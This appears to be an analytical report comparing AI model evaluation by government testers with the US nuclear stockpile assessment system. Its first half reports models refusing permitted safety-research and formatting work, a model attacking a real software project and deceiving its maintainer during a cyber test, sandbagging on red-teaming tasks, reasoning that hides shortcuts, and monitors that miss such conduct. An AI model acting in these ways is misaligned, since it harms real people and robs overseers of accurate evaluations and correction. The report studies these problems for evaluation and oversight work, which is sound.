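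The wider forecast can also be checked, more slowly, against what happens when other companies' models reach the same ability. A warning about one company's model does not stop others from catching up, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders in cyber skill. Suppose testers warn that an ability will let ordinary criminals attack hospitals, and an open-weight model with that ability appears half a year later. People can then see whether the attacks happen. A wave of them would be good evidence that the testers were right, provided that they had recorded the prediction beforehand and could eventually show it to someone else. A year without such attacks would not prove them wrong, since hospitals may have strengthened their defences by then, perhaps because of the warning.

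## When the model can tell that it is being tested

An AI model may change its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. A warhead can't do this, although instruments may disturb a component such as a detonator on a test bench. The model works from the text in front of it, and that text can contain clues, such as a suspiciously convenient tool, a computer that returns obviously fake results, or a user who doesn't behave like a real one. If the model acts on these clues, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

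Discussions of this problem often fail to distinguish three things. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may behave differently because it has recognised the test. It may also hide an ability on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. Most students still try when they know they are sitting an exam. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if people could get hurt. A model could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform without saying so, outside a test, such as when working for a customer.

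The secret benchmark under the June order measures cyber ability, so a model's ability to recognize the test matters mainly if it leads the model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A hacking exercise with a hidden piece of text to find is obviously a test, but models usually try hard at it anyway, sometimes to the point of cheating. Recognition is a much more direct problem for tests of conduct.

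### AISI's search for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. AISI used Petri, a program in which a second AI model plays the user and invents the computer's replies, so nothing the tested model does has any real effect. In each scenario, the tested model was a research assistant inside a leading AI company, with a job such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the work by deliberately doing it badly without saying so.

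Staff built five sets of scenarios. They varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

An AI grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People then read some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. AISI therefore confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

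It did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 hardly ever did. Some refusals were in defence of a model's tendency to report wrongdoing, and others were over a model helping to train itself without human approval. Outside the experiment, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help AISI staff format the descriptions of these scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. Open refusals are a nuisance for testers, but unlike quiet underperformance, they appear in the record.

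Whether the models could tell a test from real use depended on the task. AISI took records of its staff's everyday work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and used an improved version of Petri to imitate the same jobs. Researchers then showed a Claude model one real record and one imitation and asked which came from an evaluation. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. The early Opus 4.5 did best, at 62%, and most of the models did worse than chance. But when the choice was between real work and a sabotage scenario, all three Claude models tended to pick out the test. (AISI did not run these comparisons on GPT-5.)

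The models often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject as reasons for their choice. AISI had built a convincing workplace, but the tasks revealed that it was a test. Better simulation can't entirely fix this, because assistants are seldom given such tasks in real use. If they were, the same suspicion would arise there too, and the test would again imitate real use fairly.

Models raised the possibility of a test less often when nobody asked them about it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

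Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence that the early version of Opus 4.5 does not tend to sabotage research. They acknowledge that a model could have passed if it sabotaged research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

### Real targets that a model called simulated

In July 2026, two models in an AISI cyber evaluation acted against real people while one of them described its targets as part of the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project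 and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer turned it away, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. In some runs, faulty instructions had led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but it also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed.

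*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had made an honest mistake about its targets. The researchers replayed the episode in a simulation, starting from a summary of the model's earlier work, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

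Many of the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were bad, and every clearly invalid reason favoured carrying on. The researchers see this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. A model's statement that it is in a test may therefore be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the cause.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. In September, it assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cyber exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic had said that in the first three incidents Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. It later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said. A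 model that mistakes real systems for a test could be more dangerous than one that recognizes every test.

### Better conduct or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios, each with a stated target. They counted how often a model tried to carry an attack through to someone outside the exercise, and how often it stated that its tools' replies were fake.

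| Model | Tried to carry out the attack | Stated that tool replies were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

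GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. If the model treated its environment as simulated, the 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the terms of the exercise, whether or not the targets were real.

The Decoder reported that during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a benchmark's solution. OpenAI then built a test informed by the incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra exceeded its authorisation more often than Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same order in tests from before Astra's public release. Both results may be right, since the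 scenarios differed, but a government that had run only one of these tests in secret would have had little reason to suspect the other result.

### What models leave out

Many of these figures come from reading what models write while they work, and training can make that evidence less reliable. In October 2026 Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

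Similarly, if training discouraged a model from writing that it might be in a test, testers would see fewer such remarks even if the model recognised as many tests as before.

Asking a model doesn't establish whether it knew it was being tested. When AISI asked models about their cheating in cyber tests, the models did not reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in 2% of the simulated scenarios while it was working, but identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The 2% figure excludes any recognition the model did not write down, and the 45% figure may include cases where the question prompted the idea.

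Sandbagging is even harder to detect, because a model that hides an ability can look like one that lacks it. In 2024, Anthropic trained a model to underperform on purpose, and its score on a test of dangerous abilities fell to 36.1% of normal. Two years later, researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring and found that it could underperform on evaluations without being caught, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

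Both of those experiments were designed to produce sandbagging. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported it in something closer to ordinary work. Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. This is not evidence that Astra hid its cyber skills from a government tester, but red teaming draws on many of the same skills, so testers can no longer treat sandbagging as purely theoretical.

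### How much 300 clean runs prove

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If the runs are independent and the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

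Suppose the model recognises 90% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. The 270 recognised runs would have been clean however the model behaves elsewhere, so only the other 30 are informative. The upper bound rises to 3 ÷ 30, or about 10%. If the model recognises 99% of the runs, only three are informative, and the exact formula gives a bound of 63%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. A model that never misbehaves in real use would then produce the same clean record as one that always does, and extra runs would not distinguish them.

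More testing helps when the model recognizes only some of the tests. If it recognizes 90% of them, testers could restore a bound of 1% with 3,000 runs. A moderate error in the recognition rate also matters little. With Mythos 5's two rates of 2% and 45%, a hypothetical clean record of 300 runs would give bounds of about 1.0% and 1.8%. The bound worsens quickly only as recognition approaches 100%, but models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests.

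The calculation also assumes that the unrecognised runs resemble the situations people worry about. AISI's case study suggests they often won't, because the Claude models were much worse at recognising tests built around everyday programming jobs than tests that offered opportunities for sabotage. If the 30 informative runs turn out to be the most routine ones, testers will have a reasonable bound on misbehaviour in routine work but almost none on misbehaviour where it would do the most damage.

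A failure is easier to interpret than a clean record, though still open to doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. Some models say the same in real use, so testers cannot assume that the behaviour will occur only in tests.

### More realistic tests, and other replies

Testers can respond by making tests harder to recognise, and AISI has had some success. When Sonnet 4.5 compared runs from AISI's imitation of Claude Code with runs from the standard version of Petri, it judged AISI's less test-like 74% of the time. OpenAI has built a simulation from more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Using real tasks removes much of the strangeness that reveals a test, but these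 tasks seldom include the high-stakes situations that testers most want to examine.

Realism can also be dangerous. AISI's July exercise was unusually realistic in that it used the real internet and Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is building finer controls that should preserve some of the realism. Tests with less access are safer, but models may recognise them more easily. When AISI later replayed the incident, it had to leave out Astra's results because the model took its surroundings to be simulated so often that the researchers could not trust the results.

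Testers can also look for signs of something a model hasn't written down by examining the activity in its network while it works. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 after its own incidents. The analysis "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This evidence is useful, but too weak to base a release decision on.

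Further training is another way to bring out a hidden ability. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, safety training restored the sandbagging model to 95.6% of its usual performance. But the researchers had introduced the fault themselves, so they knew the model's full performance, which a government tester with an unfamiliar model would not know. In a 2025 exercise, AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which suggests that the field had not yet settled on one.

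Anthropic has also tested its auditors by giving them models with planted faults, much like the check on government testers suggested earlier. In a trial by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a human working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Because the trial included only three sabotaging models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. Anthropic had not trained these models to conceal what they were doing, so the trial provides little evidence about a model that recognises an audit and changes its behaviour in response.

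Monitoring after release avoids part of the problem, because the model is then in real use, even if it believes it is being tested. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only when it monitored the model's use inside the company, after an initial 24-hour review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues from this that control should depend mainly on staged release and live monitoring, though testing beforehand is still necessary.

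Monitors can also miss bad behaviour. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents from its own cyber exercises. The new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably detected the behaviour. But others, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Searching old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident, and the company later widened the search to roughly 481 million.

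### Whether secret questions help

Models learn from public text, so a published test can end up in the training data of a later model, which may then recognise it. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to fail them and stay below the classified threshold. Anthropic's 2024 experiment showed that training can suppress a score in this way. Keeping the questions secret makes both problems less likely, which is a good reason to do so even when they contain nothing an attacker could use.

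Secrecy does less to hide the other clues. The Claude models often recognized AISI's sabotage scenarios as tests by their stakes and subject, and a new secret question on the same subject would share those features. The test environment can also reveal the tester. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of its operators was. A classified laboratory may leave fewer traces, but if it has no outside connection, a model could take that as a clue.

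Testers who keep everything secret also lose outside help. AISI worked through its July incident with Anthropic and shared the records with METR for an independent review. Anthropic published the full record of the worst Mythos 5 incident in the company's own tests, so other researchers can challenge its revised explanation. AISI and OpenAI reached different results on Astra, and people can see this only because both published their results.

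A testing agency could publish how many test runs it carried out, and its best estimate of how often the model recognised them as tests, without revealing any of its questions. An outsider told only that a model behaved well in 300 secret tests can't tell whether the results put an upper bound of 1% or 10% on its rate of misbehaviour, or no bound at all.

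## How independent the testers are

People who cannot see how a test went have to rely on whoever ran it. In the nuclear programme, Los Alamos and Livermore have a conflict of interest because they assess weapons they designed, and a serious fault in a warhead embarrasses the laboratory that has to report it. Congress still has the designers assess their own weapons, but it also gives their rivals a part in the assessment.

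### How the weapons laboratories check one another

The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires each laboratory director to set up at least one red team that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team reviews and challenges the assessment, then reports its findings to the director. Congress moved these rules from section 2525 of Title 50 to section 6117 of Title 10 in December 2025.

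The head of the NNSA may also choose to create "dual validation teams", in which specialists from one design laboratory evaluate the other's warheads. Each team must have access to all the data from inspections and underground tests, make its own calculations and pursue its own experiments. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan* requires the NNSA to plan how every laboratory will get "full and complete access to all weapons data" for peer review.

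*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Los Alamos uses both kinds of team. The director formally appoints the red team in February. Its members read drafts of the report on each weapon, interview staff and attend the director's briefings, then submit their own report in August. Four teams from Livermore assess the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads, which are Los Alamos's responsibility. They give preliminary results to the Los Alamos specialists in April and brief the director in August. The director signs the assessment letter by 30 September.

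The red team reads reports that summarise work staff have already done and contain no new calculations. A red team can spot weak reasoning or missing evidence, but it could easily overlook a mistake in a simulation. Livermore's teams have a better chance of finding one because they work out the weapon's performance themselves.

If reviewers disagree with the designers, the director of the designers' laboratory decides, and the reviewers have no veto. For example, Livermore's team might calculate that the W88's primary releases less energy than Los Alamos believes. Los Alamos staff would hear about it in April and have several months to look for the cause. If they couldn't find it, their director could side with either team or ask for more work.

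The director does have to summarise the reviewers' findings in the letter, discuss the red team's recommendations, and identify anything that made an accurate judgement harder. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must pass the letter to the president "without change", though they can add comments. The president must forward it to Congress by 15 March. If the president misses that deadline, the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command have to brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March.

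A reviewer's objection can therefore reach Congress even if the director rejects it, but only in the director's words. On the schedule Shalles describes, Livermore's written reports were not due until December, more than two months after the Los Alamos director had signed. A director would have some room to play down an objection, but doing so would be risky because Livermore's director writes to the same people.

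### What the Foster panel criticised

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003 made red teams a legal requirement. Before that, a panel created by Congress had spent three years examining the annual assessment. Its chairman, John Foster, was a former director of Livermore, and another member was a former director of Los Alamos.

The panel's first report, *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999), found no reason to question the laboratories' verdicts up to then. But the panel worried that if everyone's goal was simply to certify, the process could later become a "looking-good" exercise in which nobody asked hard questions. It wanted the government to judge a certification's success by its accuracy, whether or not the result was favourable, and to protect anyone who gave a politically unwelcome answer.

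They also noticed that the process had fewer independent checks than one would expect from its list of participants. The Energy Secretary, the Nuclear Weapons Council and Strategic Command all reviewed the certification, but they all relied on the same detailed work. Nobody above the joint military groups responsible for individual weapons examined that work closely, and some of those groups lacked experience. This is Goldman's problem of the ten experts who repeat one teacher's opinion. Sandia also had no sister laboratory to check its non-nuclear components. Its red team must now include people from Los Alamos and Livermore, but neither laboratory does the same work as Sandia.

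The panel objected that a letter reporting the need for an explosive test would have required a higher classification than one reporting no need. Agnew and colleagues thought this might discourage people from reporting bad news, so they recommended classifying all the letters. The law now requires every submission to the president and Congress to be classified.

In March 2002 the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2002) feared that the system had become "too complacent". When someone raised a possible way for a weapon to fail, the laboratories too often found reasons not to investigate. The panel proposed a red team in each laboratory to look for possible failures, and stronger reviews between Los Alamos and Livermore. It saw competition between the two as the main reason to keep both.

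Former laboratory directors had little motive to criticize the laboratories unfairly, which makes their criticism more believable. But they also wanted new weapons factories and a faster return to explosive testing if a president ordered it, and a gloomy report helped to justify both.

### Five points of comparison

The nuclear system does little to separate the assessors from the designers, and relies mostly on checks by a rival with comparable skills and the same data. Government AI testers did not build the model they test, but usually nobody else can repeat their work.

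| | Weapons laboratories | NSA | CAISI | AISI | Auditors under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can they insist on access? | Yes, the government owns the weapons | No, developers volunteer | No, it relies on agreements | No, it relies on goodwill | Depends on the contract |
| Who sets the standard? | The Defense Department | The NSA's director | No pass mark is public | AISI chooses its tests but doesn't certify models | Not yet public |
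| Could politicians direct them? | Yes, but the letters must reach the president unchanged | Yes, it is part of the Defense Department | Yes, staff report to the White House | Yes, it is a government body | Not directly |
| Do they depend on the developer? | They are the developer | For access, and for models it uses | For access | For access | For access and fees |
| Can a second team repeat the work? | Yes, for the nuclear parts | None is known | None is known | Sometimes | Not yet known |

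### Who can insist on seeing the model

AISI cannot compel any company to hand over a model, and only new legislation would change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The goodwill of the leading developers was enough for almost three years, until September 2026.

Early that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests on an Anthropic model. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use the model for now. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports soon followed that AISI would not get early access to these models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could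 withhold new AI models*).

Politico explained on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and also gave as a reason that "they're American companies".

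The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, seventeen days after Politico's story, The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since published results for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so it only lost time with the models. But a tester who sees a model only after its release can't influence the decision to release it.

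A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could require developers to submit their models before selling them in Britain, but an American company facing conflicting demands from the British and American governments could delay its British launch. AISI's position depends partly on relations between the two governments, whatever test methods it uses.

The NSA has no legal right to the models either, since the June order, by its own terms, cannot be used to impose a licence or permit. But the NSA is backed by a government with considerable power over American companies. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, a measure Britain could not have taken. In practice, a developer would find it much easier to refuse AISI than to refuse the NSA.

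### Who sets the standard

The Defense Department, not the laboratories, decides what a nuclear weapon has to do. It specifies each type's safety, reliability and performance in one document, and the conditions it must survive between storage and target in another. A laboratory can't quietly lower a requirement that a warhead fails to meet, because any exception has to appear in the annual report on that weapon. But the laboratories have a good deal of say over how much margin is enough, so they are not fully independent of the standard.

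On the most natural reading of the June order, the director of the NSA sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models exceed it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that this authority lies under the Secretary of War rather than with a civilian body such as the Commerce Department. The firm expects the review to run as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling or consulting the public.

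Suppose the threshold is 50 on a secret scale and a model scores 52. The director could designate the model or decide that the threshold should have been 55. There might be good technical reasons for raising it, since any fixed threshold soon covers more models than officials intended. But if the same person makes both decisions in secret, an outsider can't distinguish a correction from a favour to one company. The NSA could guard against this by writing down the threshold before each test and recording the reason for every later change. An inspector or a congressional committee could use this record even if it stayed classified.

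The order does require the director to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, whose office asked developers to hold models back from AISI. These officials might notice a convenient change, but they all work for the same president, so they are better placed to catch a technical mistake than to resist a political decision. This is one argument for the federally funded outside assessors that Liu proposed.

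Private companies can also influence the standard by writing the tests. Scale AI, which wrote the DualChem chemistry benchmark, sells to AI developers and so has a reason to please them. Because the benchmark is public, chemists can at least look for signs that it favors developers.

### CAISI's changing leadership

In 2026, the Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, to lead CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department changed its mind in April, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The department picked Chris Fall instead and gave no detailed reason. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration by then, but no public evidence shows that this was why the department dropped Burns.

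Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. MeriTalk reports that Fall then spent nearly four years as a vice-president at MITRE, the non-profit that runs one of the research centres on Liu's list of possible outside assessors. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although in an April statement the department had praised the scientific leadership of Fall, whom it called the "next Director".

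Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent director and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result, and good scientists can do good work under an acting director. But a leader without a secure position is badly placed to deliver unwelcome news. The White House also has a stake in the results. It wants American companies to stay ahead, it negotiates safety commitments with them, and it would have to answer for a disaster involving a model that government staff had tested.

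The weapons laboratories also face pressure. A private company operates Los Alamos under a contract with the NNSA, which pays for the work and can decide whether Livermore's optional teams exist. But the law specifies which questions a laboratory director must answer, by what date and to whom, so Congress would notice a missing letter. CAISI's director has no comparable duty, so a failure to report would be less noticeable.

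AISI is also part of a government, and British ministers have good reasons to avoid quarrels with American technology companies and with Washington. The best public evidence of its independence is probably its report on the July incident, which embarrassed AISI itself as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The government as customer and opponent

The US government wants to use the models it tests. The June order, published in the Federal Register, directs officials to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, available to federal agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks.

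The government's relations with Anthropic show how complicated this can become. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not accept restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Even so, Mitchell noted in April that the NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, was reportedly using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to only about 40 organisations. By late June, parts of the agency had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

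Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

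In one week of September, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic to keep its models from British testers. That same week, the government won a court ruling that the company was a security risk, and Anthropic signed the president's safety accord. Throughout that week, the NSA's director had the authority to decide whether Anthropic's models counted as covered frontier models.

These interests could push a verdict in different directions. The framework in the June order offers the government early access to covered models, so an agency that wants that access has a reason to set the threshold low. An agency in a hurry to use a model has a reason to play down its faults, while officials in a legal fight with the developer might be tempted to exaggerate them. Even an outsider who knew about all of these interests wouldn't know which way to adjust the verdict.

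The NSA has good reason to measure a model's abilities carefully if it plans to rely on the model for cyber operations, because those operations will suffer if it misjudges what the model can do. Strategic Command is in a similar position with nuclear weapons, and its commander takes advice from retired weapons experts before writing the annual letter. But an agency's need for accurate results is a weaker reason to trust what it tells others, because it may prefer that competitors, courts or foreign governments believe something false.

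### Dependence on the developer

One clear advantage of a government tester over a private auditor is that the developer doesn't pay it. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so neither loses income if it gives Anthropic or OpenAI unfavorable results.

AISI still depends on developers for access to their models, which money can't easily replace. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an institute that displeases one of them could lose access to a large share of the models it tests. Anthropic left AISI out of the tests on Mythos 5.1 soon after the institute caught Mythos 5 using fake identities to deceive a real person. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings. The White House's request is a more likely explanation than revenge, especially since it also applied to OpenAI. But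 when access is voluntary, people can still suspect retaliation, and testers who want to see the next model may hesitate to publish harsh findings about the current one.

Testers and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing leading specialists into government even though it pays less than private companies. Someone who takes a pay cut to work there may care a great deal about the public interest and may still return to industry a few years later. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave a tester with few people who understand how the models work.

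The nuclear field had a similar shortage of independent experts. Agnew and colleagues estimated in 1999 that the United States had perhaps 150 weapon designers with experience of explosive testing, most of them retired, and expected about 50 to remain by 2020. They suggested using the retired designers as reviewers. Retirees have less to lose by annoying a former employer. AI is too young a field to have many retired experts, but former employees with no remaining financial stake in a developer could do some of the same work.

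#### Auditors hired by the companies

The newest outside checks rely on private auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as the subjects of the September accord. On 3 December, the president's AI task force and the companies set dates for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

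By 31 December, each of the six companies must hire an auditor and form its own team to monitor the safety of its models. Stan reports that the January dates cover reviews by company boards as well as control standards. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is also the Director of National Intelligence and oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The people supervising the audits are therefore closely connected to those supervising the NSA's tests.

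Competition for clients could make these auditors cautious. The accord has only six signatories, so a firm that audited all of them and lost one would lose a sixth of its clients under the accord. Many audit firms in other industries have hundreds of clients and can more easily drop a difficult one. The public could judge the risk better if the companies disclosed which auditors they had hired, how much they were paying and whether they could dismiss an auditor before it reported.

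An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Developers will no longer be able to skip an audit when they expect bad news, but because they choose and pay their auditors, they can still look for lenient ones. Unless someone else chooses the auditors, the state will have to check their work too.

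### A second team

A second team can check an AI model more easily than a warhead. Livermore needs weapons data, specialised codes and sometimes expensive experiments to check a Los Alamos design. AI testers can give another team an exact copy of the model and of the test, then compare the answers.

After AISI's July incident, AISI published its investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project (AISI, 2026), and Anthropic carried out its own. Each had a reason to blame the other, because AISI had designed the exercise and Anthropic had built the model. Anthropic nevertheless acknowledged that faults in the exercise did not explain everything the model had done. Because this admission went against Anthropic's own interest, it is more credible than another endorsement from a friendly expert would be.

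A second team adds less if it shares the first team's blind spots. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's testing software. Sharing software makes a test much easier to repeat, but a fault in the software could produce the same wrong answer in several countries. The Foster panel had a similar worry about three nuclear reviews that all depended on the same detailed work. The most useful second team would first repeat the original test exactly, to catch errors in running it, and then try its own tools and tasks.

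The September request showed how fragile the existing arrangement is. For a short time, the White House told developers to make Britain's AISI wait, which had been the most experienced government team outside the United States that could examine the same models before release. Testing in sequence can still give an independent second opinion if the later team doesn't see the earlier team's findings. But the developers began selling Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models without waiting for AISI.

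The June order does not assign a second team to repeat the NSA's benchmark. Such a team would need security clearances, a copy of the model and the secret questions, but not a nuclear test site or a stadium-sized laser. It could probably repeat at least the automated tests within the order's 30 days.

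## What outsiders can check when the results are secret

Few people will serve on a second team with security clearances and a copy of the model. Everyone else has to judge secret testing by what the government publishes about it, and the nuclear weapons programme publishes more than one might expect.

A reader without a clearance can learn that the United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023, which types it keeps, and what the NNSA plans to do with each type. Congress publicly debates the programme's budget, which included about $19 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2024. The Energy Department has published a list of the country's nuclear tests with their dates and places. Anyone can read the law that sets out what the laboratory directors must report and when, as well as the outside reviews of QMU, including their criticisms.

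Outsiders cannot see a warhead's design, detailed test data, the margin at any gate or the classified text of a director's letter. They can judge the method and the procedure, but they have to take the condition of any particular warhead on trust.

AI testing varies more from one body to another:

| | Weapons laboratories | NSA benchmark | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Public, in detail | Secret | $10 million a year | About eight times CAISI's |
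| How the tests work | Method public, data secret | Secret | Public for several Chinese models | Public for many tests, along with the software |
| What they assess | Every warhead type, every year | Unknown | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, most of them unpublished | Known only for the models it reports on |
| Results | Secret | Secret | Public for several Chinese models | Public for many named models |
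| Outside reviews | Several, with public versions | None known | None known | METR received the records of the July incident |

AISI has become more open. In its first published results, in May 2024, it identified the models only by colours such as Red and Purple, so nobody could compare the scores with other testers' results. By 2026 it was naming models, stating token budgets and describing its practice networks. It still withholds dangerous details in biology and chemistry, as well as whatever developers tell it in confidence. It also chooses which results to report, and outsiders don't know whether the unreported ones differ.

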